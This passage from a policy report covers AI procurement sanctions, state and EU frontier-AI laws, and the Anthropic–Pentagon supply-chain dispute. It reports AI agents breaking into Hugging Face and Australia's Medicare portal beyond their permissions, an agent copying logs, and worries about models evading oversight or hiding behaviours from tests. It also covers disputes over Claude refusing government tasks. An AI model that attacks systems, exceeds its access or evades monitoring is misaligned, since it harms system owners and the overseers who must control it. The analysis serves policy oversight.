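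SB 53 was in force. Its exception for evaluations covers tests designed to provoke deception of the developer, whereas this test was meant to measure hacking skill. The harder question is again whether the agents' conduct showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. Hundreds of agents joining an attack that no person had authorised is much better evidence of that than one agent copying logs. California keeps these incident reports out of its public records, so outsiders can't easily check whether OpenAI filed one. The state sued the company over the attack in November.

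The EU code seems to fit best because it requires developers to report serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks, within five days of becoming aware that their model was involved.

The week that passed before the break-in was noticed matters more than the differences between reporting deadlines. A developer that took as long to notice a break-in could comply fully with New York's 72-hour rule and still report it ten days after it happened. Under California's 15-day rule, the report could come after 22 days. A shorter deadline wouldn't help developers notice break-ins sooner, but logs that agents can't alter and an alarm on traffic leaving a test environment might.

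The House members concluded that voluntary self-reporting isn't enough, and cited similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta. Their argument for independent oversight is good, since a company investigating itself has reason to play down what it finds. But the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, one of the bills they want passed, concerns public reporting on training data, algorithms and data collection. It's hard to see how such reporting would have alerted OpenAI or Hugging Face any sooner.

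### The Medicare portal

A month before that attack, in June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

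The breach happened in June and the government heard about it in September, so at least 63 days passed, more than four times California's limit. This does not show that OpenAI missed a deadline in the table, because none of those rules clearly required it to tell Australia anything. FedRAMP and the contract clauses protect American government customers. Under SB 53, reports go to California, and under the EU code, they go to Brussels. None of these rules requires a developer to notify the owner of a system that its agent has broken into.

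Australia's privacy law requires organisations to report serious breaches of the data they hold. This works when the organisation discovers the breach, but in this case the government apparently had to wait for someone else to reveal it.

Governments could close this gap by requiring developers to tell the owner of any system that one of their agents enters without permission. Developers could fairly object that an agent may visit thousands of websites a day, that the owner may be hard to identify, and that a duty to report every failed login would overwhelm officials with notices. A threshold would address most of these objections. For example, developers might have to report only when an agent gets into a non-public system or reads non-public data. A government that is already a customer can put the duty in its contract without waiting for a law, and can extend it to all its departments'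 systems, including those unrelated to the purchase.

### New models for agencies, weeks later

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, after a review by the Trump administration. *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval* (Stan, 2026) describes it as the first American frontier model cleared for release through a government access process. On 4 August, *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (Kelley, 2026) reported that agencies could now use the GPT-5.6 models through the FedRAMP-authorized ChatGPT Enterprise. One of those models had been involved in an autonomous attack weeks earlier.

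OpenAI widened access again on 10 September, 15 days after the independent review came out. Its *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* announces a multi-year agreement with GSA that waives licence fees, normally $15 per user per month, and halves the price of usage. An agency with 20,000 users would save $300,000 a month on licences. OpenAI also extended the offer to state, local and tribal governments and promised more support for their cyber defenders, who want a model that is good at finding weaknesses in computer systems.

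None of this appears to have conflicted with FedRAMP's rules. FedRAMP certifies the service, and the attack originated elsewhere. To add a model, the provider only has to notify customers, and FedRAMP does not test the model's behaviour. A model can therefore be involved in a break-in in July and reach federal staff in August without the service losing its certification or anyone breaking a rule.

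This doesn't mean that agencies received a dangerous product. The agents in July had a hacking task and the tools to carry it out. The certified ChatGPT website offers only chat, so a caseworker who uses it to shorten a letter gives it little opportunity to attack anyone. The risk is greater with the certified API, because an integrator can use it to build agents that open files and run programs. Before approving such an agent, an authorizing official should ask OpenAI what it changed after July and test whether the agent stays within its permissions when exceeding them would make the task easier.

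## Suspension, exclusion and legal liability

ChatGPT kept its FedRAMP certification after the July break-in at Hugging Face, but the government has several ways to act against a developer that breaks its promises or loses an agency's trust. The table lists them roughly from mildest to most severe.

| Sanction | Who decides | Proof needed | How a developer can challenge it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction plan | FedRAMP or the agency | A gap or breach on record | Fix the gap, or dispute the finding in writing |
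| Suspended use | The agency | None, under the GSA clause | Write to the contracting officer; claim any money owed |
| Loss of certification | FedRAMP | Failure to keep up the required duties | Ask FedRAMP to reconsider, then possibly sue |
| Termination for cause | Contracting officer | A breach, which the government must prove if the developer appeals | A board of contract appeals within 90 days, or the Court of Federal Claims within 12 months |
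| False Claims Act liability | A federal court | A knowing and material falsehood, shown to be more likely than not | A federal appeals court |
| Debarment | The agency's debarring official | A serious cause, shown to be more likely than not | Respond within 30 days, then sue in a federal district court |
| Supply-chain risk designation | The head of the agency | A written finding that exclusion is necessary and that milder measures are not reasonably available | Ask the agency to reconsider; the court depends on the statute |

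### From a correction plan to termination

If an assessor finds that a developer keeps conversations for longer than it promised, the developer usually starts by writing a correction plan that states what it will fix, who will do it and by when. A contracting officer can add pressure with a cure notice, which typically gives a company ten days to fix a breach. This is the best stage for the developer to argue its case, because it can show a repair to people who know the system.

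The GSA AI clause lets an agency stop using a model at any time, and an authorizing official can also withdraw the authorization to operate. The developer can ask for payment it is owed, but it can't make the agency resume using the model.

Losing a FedRAMP certification is worse because it affects every agency customer at once. Each agency could in theory keep the service and accept the risk itself, but it would have to gather its own evidence.

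Under the GSA clause, a company whose contract is terminated for cause may also have to pay decommissioning costs of up to 25% of the order. Other agencies can see the termination in federal records when they consider the company's future bids. If a board later finds that the government lacked good cause, it normally treats the termination as one for the government's convenience. The company is then paid for the work it did but doesn't get the contract back.

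### False statements about security

The False Claims Act lets the government recover three times its losses, plus a penalty for each false claim, from a company that knowingly cheats it. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth, so an executive who signs a security statement without checking it can make the company liable. The Justice Department can sue, and so can employees, including engineers, who often know about a security gap long before any official does. An employee who sues does so on the government's behalf and keeps a share of any money recovered.

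An ordinary compliance gap can become a fraud case, as in the $4.6 million settlement that critics of CMMC self-assessment cite. The Justice Department announced the settlement with MORSECORP, a Massachusetts defence contractor, in March 2025. In January 2021, the company had reported a score of 104 out of 110 for compliance with SP 800-171. In July 2022, a consultant put the real score at minus 142. MORSECORP didn't correct the figure until June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed it. It had also used an outside email host without making sure that the host met security requirements equivalent to FedRAMP's moderate baseline. The whistleblower in the case received $851,000.

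A low score is not fraud by itself. If MORSECORP had reported the consultant's figure in July 2022, it might have lost work, but it could much more easily have denied knowingly misleading anybody. Candour also helps because an agency that knows about a violation may keep paying. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court held that a falsehood must be material to the government's decision to pay, and that if an agency keeps paying despite knowing about a violation, that is strong evidence that the violation wasn't material.

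Developers make such statements in their FedRAMP packages, their yearly CMMC affirmations and the attestations they sign for prime contractors. If a developer sold a $2 million service after falsely claiming that it encrypted stored conversations, and a court treated the full price as the government's loss, the developer would owe three times that amount, or $6 million, before penalties.

### Debarment

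Debarment bars a company from new contracts across the executive branch, usually for up to three years. It is meant to protect the government from unreliable suppliers, not to punish them. Fraud is a common cause, but a serious failure to perform can be enough. The debarring official also considers what the company has done since, so a developer that has replaced the managers responsible and hired an outside assessor has a real chance of avoiding debarment.

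Federal rules also bar contractors from giving a debarred company a subcontract worth more than $45,000 without a compelling reason. The rules exempt commercial off-the-shelf items, which might include an ordinary chatbot subscription.

Two statutes let officials designate a company a supply-chain risk without accusing it of fraud or poor work, and the Pentagon used both against Anthropic.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

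Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes a relationship between Anthropic and the government that had been going well. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic held a Top Secret facility clearance, granted after 18 months of vetting, and in June 2025 Claude was authorized at FedRAMP High and at impact levels 4 and 5. A contract worth up to $200 million followed in July. Throughout this time, Anthropic's terms for defence users prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

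That autumn, the department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". The company agreed to drop most of them but wanted assurances on those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to select and attack targets on its own, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier if it disagreed.

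The Pentagon refused to accept any restrictions. On 24 February 2026, Secretary Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. The second threat seems inconsistent with the first, since it would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

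The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments that relied on it six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". HHS said it would disable its enterprise version of Claude, and the Department of Veterans Affairs suspended access.

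Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. It rested largely on a four-page memorandum by Under Secretary Emil Michael, who had been negotiating the contract. On 4 March, Michael emailed Anthropic about the latest draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Two statutes and two rulings

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A defence provision that Congress drafted in 2010 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
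| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious functions, extracting data or other manipulation |
| Reviewing court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit only, within 60 days |
| Result for Anthropic | Set aside on 27 August 2026 | Upheld, 2-1, on 25 September 2026 |

Anthropic challenged both designations on 9 March. In California, Lin blocked the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for the company on nearly all its claims in August. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand.

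She also found that Anthropic didn't fit the definition in section 3252, which Congress aimed at covert acts by hostile parties rather than open disagreements over contract terms. The department had also broken its own procedures. Hegseth had to consider milder measures and explain to Congress why they wouldn't work, but the record contained no such discussion. The risk assessment should have come from the under secretary for intelligence, not from Michael. The government conceded that no statute authorized Hegseth's order that contractors cut all ties with the company.

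The case under section 4713 went to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, which refused in April to suspend the designation while the case continued. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a limited financial risk to one company against judicial control over how the department obtains AI during an active military conflict.

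In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion in an opinion by Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao. The majority rejected the First Amendment claim, holding that the department had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because the company supported AI regulation. It also found that the department had given Anthropic a fair chance to contest the decision, though that chance came afterwards.

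The two courts therefore disagree about why the government acted, but not necessarily about the statutes. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the appeals court had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of section 3252 and held only that it didn't control a case under the broader law.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October. Its petition argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). On 20 November, with the petition still undecided, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since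 2018. The section 4713 designation remains in force unless the full court rehears the case and rules for Anthropic.

### Is a developer's influence a security risk?

The government argues that a military that depends on a model also depends on whoever trains it. A developer can train its next model to refuse certain tasks, and soldiers might discover this in the middle of an operation. The majority noted that Claude's restrictions had more than once stopped it from performing tasks for government users. There had also been a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms allowed the use of Claude in an overseas operation. Thayer (2026), who supported the department in court, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a supplier is free to criticise the government and decline its business, but that the military faces real uncertainty when the supplier keeps control over lawful uses.

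Anthropic replied that it has no "back door or remote 'kill switch'". Once Anthropic delivers a model for defence use, it can't change the model, shut it down or see the prompts. The department and its cloud providers test each new version and decide whether to install it. Lin found this evidence undisputed. By the summer the government had stopped arguing that Anthropic could interfere during an operation, and relied instead on the risk of a tampered update. The appeals court accepted a version of that argument, reasoning that the department can't keep using models "trapped in amber" and will eventually need new ones.

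The argument about updates has some merit, because ordinary tests can miss a hidden behaviour, but it applies to every developer. The government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings are opaque. Anthropic differed from other developers in openly insisting on two restrictions, and a restriction stated in a contract is much easier to plan for than a hidden one.

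The incidents are also weaker evidence than they appear. One involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model rather than the government version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Before the designation, Amodei told the department that he had no objection to Claude's use in the overseas operation.

The legal dispute depends on the meaning of "manipulate". CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority took it to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something. No bad motive was needed, because what mattered was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it." CCIA is a technology trade group that backed Anthropic in court, but its concern about the breadth of this definition is reasonable. Every developer controls its model by training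 it, so the definition by itself excludes very little.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside the words before it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", and concluded that the law covers deliberate subversion by deceptive means, not a contractor honestly enforcing limits the government dislikes. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between accepting the Secretary's terms and risking designation as a security threat. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's records describe different threats.

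Henderson's reading is better. Congress could have written a law about suppliers whose terms are too restrictive, but an openly negotiated contract term doesn't fit well with "sabotage" and "extract data". The majority can point out that Congress wrote "any person" where the older law has "an adversary", which suggests a wider reach. That change makes it easier to cover a careless or disloyal American supplier, but it doesn't turn every refusal into manipulation.

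Both courts accept that the Pentagon can choose another supplier. The designation also stopped contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. The majority thought this was a reasonable alternative to examining every contractor's use of the model. But the department could have told contractors not to use Claude in particular work without calling Anthropic a security risk. The Justice Department said the same about the section 3252 designation, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, a page from the law firm Wiley Rein. Such an instruction looks like a less intrusive measure, and the statute allows exclusion only when there isn't one.

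### Meeting every control and losing the contract

The Pentagon didn't accuse Anthropic of failing a security control. A developer can meet a security baseline and still refuse to allow some of the uses the buyer wants, and the head of the agency may still not trust it.

A developer can correct most failures to meet a security baseline. If an assessor finds weak encryption, the developer can replace it and ask for another test. It is much harder to prove that a future model won't contain an unwanted restriction. In California, the government argued that Anthropic could secretly alter a model to reflect its own moral judgements "regardless of DoW's contractual rights". Lin took this as a concession that accepting the Pentagon's terms wouldn't have protected the company.

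The consequences depend on the customer. If the army depot's repair assistant runs on Claude, the integrator has to replace the model, even if the service meets impact level 5 and has never refused a repair question. The benefits agency can keep using Claude for its letters, because the surviving designation covers the Pentagon's procurement and Lin ruled against the government-wide ban. Under the statutory ban on DeepSeek and other listed foreign AI, by contrast, an integrator can check a product's origin before starting work.

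Some contractors may stop using Claude entirely to avoid maintaining two sets of products. Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* reports that lawyers at Blank Rome advise contractors to consider doing so. Anthropic told the California court that the full set of measures could cut its revenue from defence contractors and related customers by 50% to 100%, and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

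An official should ask about use restrictions before the security review begins, and test whether the model refuses any work the agency needs. The developer should also state its limits then. If the two sides can't agree, they will find out before spending 18 months on a clearance. Contract terms on testing new versions and changing suppliers also reduce the danger of a sudden refusal, but they can't stop a Secretary from deciding that the supplier is a risk.

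### The FTC and California

Regulators outside procurement can act on behalf of consumers and the public whether or not a developer sells to government. In mid-October 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer-protection violations. The agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Later that month, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

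The FTC is using its general power over unfair or deceptive practices. A misleading promise to the public can be enough for it to bring a case, even without a government contract or a false invoice. A company can ask the commission to narrow or cancel a demand for documents, and can challenge a final order in a federal appeals court. So far, the FTC has announced an investigation but no finding that either company broke the law.

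An FTC case can lead to additional security requirements. In 2020, the commission settled with the video-calling company Zoom over claims about its encryption and required the company to run a security programme with independent assessments every two years. A similar order against an AI developer would apply to its commercial service, including parts that FedRAMP has never reviewed. Officials could also compare the developer's public promises with what it told them.

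California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026).

The suit concerns harm that the procurement sanctions largely do not address. An agency that objected to the attack could stop buying from OpenAI, but no contract term allowed it to make the company improve its tests. If California wins, a court may be able to order changes to how OpenAI builds and tests its models. Those changes could also affect the models that federal staff use, even though no agency is a party to the case.

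## Fitting procurement rules to general AI law

Procurement rules apply to a company because it sells to government, whereas general AI laws apply because of the size of its models or its business, whoever its customers are. California, for example, did not need a contract with OpenAI to sue it over the Hugging Face attack.

A 12-person company that adapts models for army repair depots has to protect the army's drawings, but it doesn't train any models large enough for California's frontier-model law to apply. That law would require a laboratory that trained one of the world's most capable models to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, even if the laboratory refused all government work and so didn't need FedRAMP certification.

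The developer behind the letter assistant has duties under both procurement rules and general AI law, while the assistant's integrator and cloud host usually have only the procurement duties. In New York, for example, companies that only host, license or build on other firms' models don't count as frontier developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

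### Who the laws cover

| Law | Models covered | Developers with the heaviest duties | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Annual revenue over $500 million | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Annual revenue over $500 million | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Frontier models, as in the other two states | Large frontier developers | Start of 2027; audits from 2028 |
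| EU AI Act | All general-purpose models, with stricter rules normally above 10²⁵ operations | Any revenue | Duties since 2 August 2025; fines since 2 August 2026 |

California's threshold is 10²⁶ training operations, each a single arithmetic step. The EU's is 10²⁵, so a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations would face the EU's stricter rules and none of California's.

California counts the computing power used for later fine-tuning, as well as for the original training, toward its threshold for a frontier model. But the benefits agency's integrator wouldn't become a frontier developer by fine-tuning a huge open-weight model on 5,000 old letters, because AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) requires a company to have used, or intend to use, that much computing power itself.

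Computing power is easy to measure, but it only roughly indicates how dangerous a model is. A developer that learns to train more efficiently can build a more capable model and stay below the threshold. Starting by 1 January 2027, California's technology department must recommend every year whether to change the definitions.

### What the states require

SB 53 requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe how the company secures unreleased weights against insiders and outsiders, how it uses outside assessors, and how it handles models that might evade oversight inside the company. The developer must review the framework every year and, within 30 days of making a material change, publish the new version and explain why it made the change. It must also send California's emergency office a summary, normally every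 three months, of the risks from using its models internally.

The law doesn't set a minimum level of security, but California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation, including a failure to follow the developer's own framework. A company that promises two-person approval for every export of its weights breaks the law if it lets one engineer export them alone, but it probably wouldn't if it had promised only "appropriate access controls." This gives developers a reason to promise less, although a vague framework may look bad to customers.

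Smaller frontier developers must also publish basic facts about new models and report critical incidents, but the section on fines covers only large ones.

SB 53 also protects employees whose work concerns critical safety incidents. For example, a security engineer who finds model weights on an unprotected laptop, and reasonably believes that this creates a specific and substantial catastrophic danger, can report it to state or federal authorities, and the developer can't retaliate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

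**New York** rewrote its law to resemble California's. The governor signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025 and the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The statement of purpose published by the New York State Senate repeats California's almost word for word in places, so a developer should be able to use one framework for both states with few changes. The New York law covers models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, which would include a model trained in Texas and sold to a bank in Manhattan.

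Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* gives the maximum fine as $1 million per violation. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) gives that figure for a first violation, so a developer would need to check the statute to see whether the maximum is higher for a second. New York has already opened registration for large developers.

Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026 that also requires annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes this as the first such requirement in any state. An audit could reveal that a developer had broken a promise. Without audits, California would learn this only from an employee or after a theft.

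All three laws build on what leading developers already did voluntarily. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that state bills mirroring industry practice became law while the most demanding ones failed. Building on existing practice makes the laws easier to comply with, but they may not improve security much at the companies that were already the most careful.

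### The EU AI Act and its code

The EU AI Act's security requirements go further than those in the state laws. A provider of a model with systemic risk, the Act's term for the most capable general-purpose models, must adequately protect the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching this threshold or of learning that it will.

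The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) explains how a provider can meet this duty. The provider names the attackers its security should stop, including insiders and outside hackers who don't work for a state. It also keeps a register of the devices and places that hold its model weights, and encrypts the weights in storage and in transit. A provider can reject the code, but must then show the Commission another way of complying with the Act.

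Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with $20 billion in revenue could be fined $600 million, compared with $1 million for one violation in California. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models they released before August 2025 into compliance.

The scope of the Act's incident-reporting duty is less certain. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that it depends on one definition, and that the uncertainty may partly explain why OpenAI didn't report an incident involving RubyGems, a library of software packages, in May 2026. The institute favours reading the duty according to its purpose.

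The Act excludes AI systems supplied exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. A developer that sells the same model to the public can't rely on that exclusion for the public version, even if a military is its largest customer.

### The attempt to replace state laws

The Trump administration and some members of Congress want one national standard for AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal a state statute.

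In March 2026, the White House urged Congress to stop states from regulating AI development, calling it "an inherently interstate phenomenon". States would still have been able to set rules for their own use of AI, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, followed in June with a draft called the Great American AI Act. It covered subjects from workforce training to international standards (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*). For three years, it would have overridden state laws on developing AI models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) called the draft the best federal safety framework yet proposed, but judged it harmful overall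 because it would override so many state laws.

In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, a narrower bill that would override state rules on transparency, auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic risks from frontier AI. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026), the bill targets SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 but preserves laws protecting minors, rules for companies that deploy AI, and states' own procurement rules. Texas could still require TX-RAMP certification, and California could ask for an independent audit in its own contracts even if it could no longer require one by statute.

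The FRONTIER Act would apply above 10²⁶ operations and increase a developer's duties with its size:

| Size of developer | Revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months | Main additional duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Publish a report on each new model; report critical incidents |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a framework; register; hire an independent auditor every year |
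| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Hire a federally licensed organisation to assess continuously whether its safeguards are adequate |

Because the bill counts spending on AI, some start-ups that California's SB 53 treats as small would count as large under the bill. One example would be a company with $300 million in annual revenue that had spent $2 billion on AI. A new under secretary at the Commerce Department would set the minimum contents of a framework, so a developer couldn't meet its duties with a vague promise. Theft of a model's weights would also count as a critical incident, even if nobody got hurt.

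The bill would allow fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional suspension order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) could become weaker over time. It directs the under secretary to consider advances in efficiency when reviewing the computing threshold, but permits only increases. If developers learn to train equally dangerous models with half the computing power, the threshold should fall, but Congress would have to pass another law to lower it.

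In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* still listed the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported in August that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted the committee to take up the bill in September and add rules on containing models, prompted by the Hugging Face break-in. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor. Developers should keep preparing for January in New York and Illinois, since a pending bill doesn't suspend either state's law.

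### Testing agreements and private safety measures

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. Its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, signed the first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. These agreements gave government researchers access to major new models before and after release. The researchers can look for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards that a FedRAMP assessor wouldn't examine.

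An agreement to allow testing isn't an approval of the model. Before relying on such an agreement, an official should ask which version CAISI tested, what it looked for, and what the developer changed as a result. Testing a model's ability to help with hacking gives the benefits agency little evidence about whether the model will quote the right appeal deadline.

Compulsory tests might not add much unless CAISI had enough staff. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposal to require tests before release and noted that CAISI couldn't block a model. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model. The institute suggested that government assessors could be faster and more independent than a new private industry, because there are only about five frontier laboratories. The FRONTIER Act instead relies on federally licensed private assessors, who are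 subject to rules against conflicts of interest.

The administration has also used less formal methods. ARI (2026), a group that campaigns for AI regulation, wrote in August 2026 that the administration was regularly preventing releases of frontier models "based on unspecified criteria". GPT-5.6 had been released in July, after a government review. Tucker (2026) reported on 5 August that the White House was working with companies on secret safety measures. Lawmakers called the strategy "ad-hoc", while large technology companies proposed ways to prevent interruptions to federal contracts.

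Some safety measures should stay secret, since a detailed description of how a laboratory contains a model skilled at hacking could help someone release it. SB 53 already allows for this by letting a developer remove sensitive details from its published documents, as long as it explains what kind of information it removed and why, where it can do so safely. If the whole arrangement is secret, an agency official can't check whether the developer kept its word, and a smaller competitor can't tell what it would have to do to get the same treatment.

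The FRONTIER Act would make its emergency orders the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Officials would have to state their reasons for each order, and the developer could challenge it in court. Officials could still restrict models on other grounds, such as export control.

### One set of controls for many rules

A developer can keep a control map, which lists each safeguard once with every rule it helps to meet. This avoids much of the repeated work of building a separate security programme for each law. OpenAI has published something similar in its Frontier Governance Framework, which links the company's practices to SB 53 and the EU code (Nolan, *OpenAI Mapped Its Safety Stack to the Law*).

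The table maps evidence about weight protection to the procurement controls and the newer laws.

| Evidence | SP 800-53 | State laws | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of every copy of the weights, its encryption and who holds the keys | SC-28(1), if the developer names weights as covered information | Supports the framework's account of weight security | Supports the register and encryption measures |
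| Test showing that one engineer can't export the weights alone | AC-3(2), which is in no baseline | Proves the developer follows its framework, if the framework promises this | Supports protection against insiders |
| Time taken to detect a large dummy file leaving the network | SC-7(10), which is in no baseline | Proves the same for any promise about network monitoring | Supports protection against outside thieves |
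| Statement of which attackers the security should stop | Not required | Useful in the framework | Required |
| FedRAMP assessor's report | Covers controls in the certified service | Covers any weights there, but perhaps not the training cluster | Has the same gap |

The list of copies is probably the most useful item, because it helps with every set of rules in the table. An Illinois auditor might also accept the export test in 2028, but would have more reason to trust a test run by someone outside the company.

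Developers might eventually be able to meet California's incident-reporting requirement by filing a federal report. SB 53 lets the state's emergency office designate a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least as strict as California's and is intended to address catastrophic risk. A developer can then choose to follow the federal rule instead, but if it misses the federal deadline, it also breaks California law. FedRAMP's reporting rule probably wouldn't qualify, because it concerns federal data and services rather than catastrophic risk.

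The map should also record where the rules pull in different directions:

- **Keeping and deleting records.** A developer that removes details from a document it publishes under SB 53 must keep the originals for five years. The GSA clause requires it to delete government data when a contract ends. If a risk assessment quotes a claimant's letter, the developer could owe both duties for the same page. It should describe the incident without quoting the letter.
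- **Federal contracts.** SB 53 gives way where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. For the letter assistant, the agency's contract is with the integrator. A secrecy term that the integrator passes down may therefore not release the developer from California's rules, so the developer should check this before it signs.
- **Different words for the same weights.** SB 53 covers "unreleased" weights, and a developer might argue that a model on sale through an API has been released. The FRONTIER Act refers to "nonpublic" weights, which plainly includes that model. The safer course is to protect all weights that outsiders can't download.

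When two rules differ only in strictness, a developer can usually follow the stricter one, though it shouldn't do so automatically. Two-person approval makes sense for exporting a frontier model's weights, but requiring it for every small experimental model would slow researchers without protecting much.

### When a rule changes

On 1 January 2027, the New York law takes effect and FedRAMP's Consolidated Rules become mandatory, while the Illinois law takes effect at about the same time. A developer could handle each change in five steps:

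1. **Record the version.** Each entry in the map gives the date and edition of the rule, and names an employee who watches for changes. An entry that says only "RAISE Act" could refer to the version of December 2025 or the quite different one of March 2026.
2. **Identify what changed.** A new definition may bring in models that the company had left out, whereas a new deadline may affect only the incident team.
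3. **Compare the evidence with the new wording.** An engineer and a lawyer decide whether the existing test is enough, needs repeating or no longer matters.
4. **Change the practice before the promise.** If the company publishes a stricter framework before its engineers can follow it, it breaks SB 53 the same day.
5. **Update everyone who relies on it.** This includes the security record for FedRAMP, the integrator's attestations and any affected contract. The company keeps the old version of the map, because earlier contracts may still refer to it.

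If the FRONTIER Act became law on 1 March 2027, for example, the under secretary would have until 28 August to issue the minimum requirements for frameworks. An existing large developer would need its federal framework and first audit by 1 March 2028. It could start in September by comparing its California framework with the federal requirements. Although the new law overrides state rules, the developer should keep complying with SB 53 until its lawyers have established when the override takes effect and which duties it removes.

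### Contracts ahead of legislation

Supporters of using government buying power can point to its speed. GSA's AI clause went from first draft to mandatory use in less than eight months. A buyer can also be more specific than current state law. SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it protects its model weights. An agency, however, could refuse to buy unless that protection would stop a cybercrime syndicate, which is the standard for RAND's third security level.

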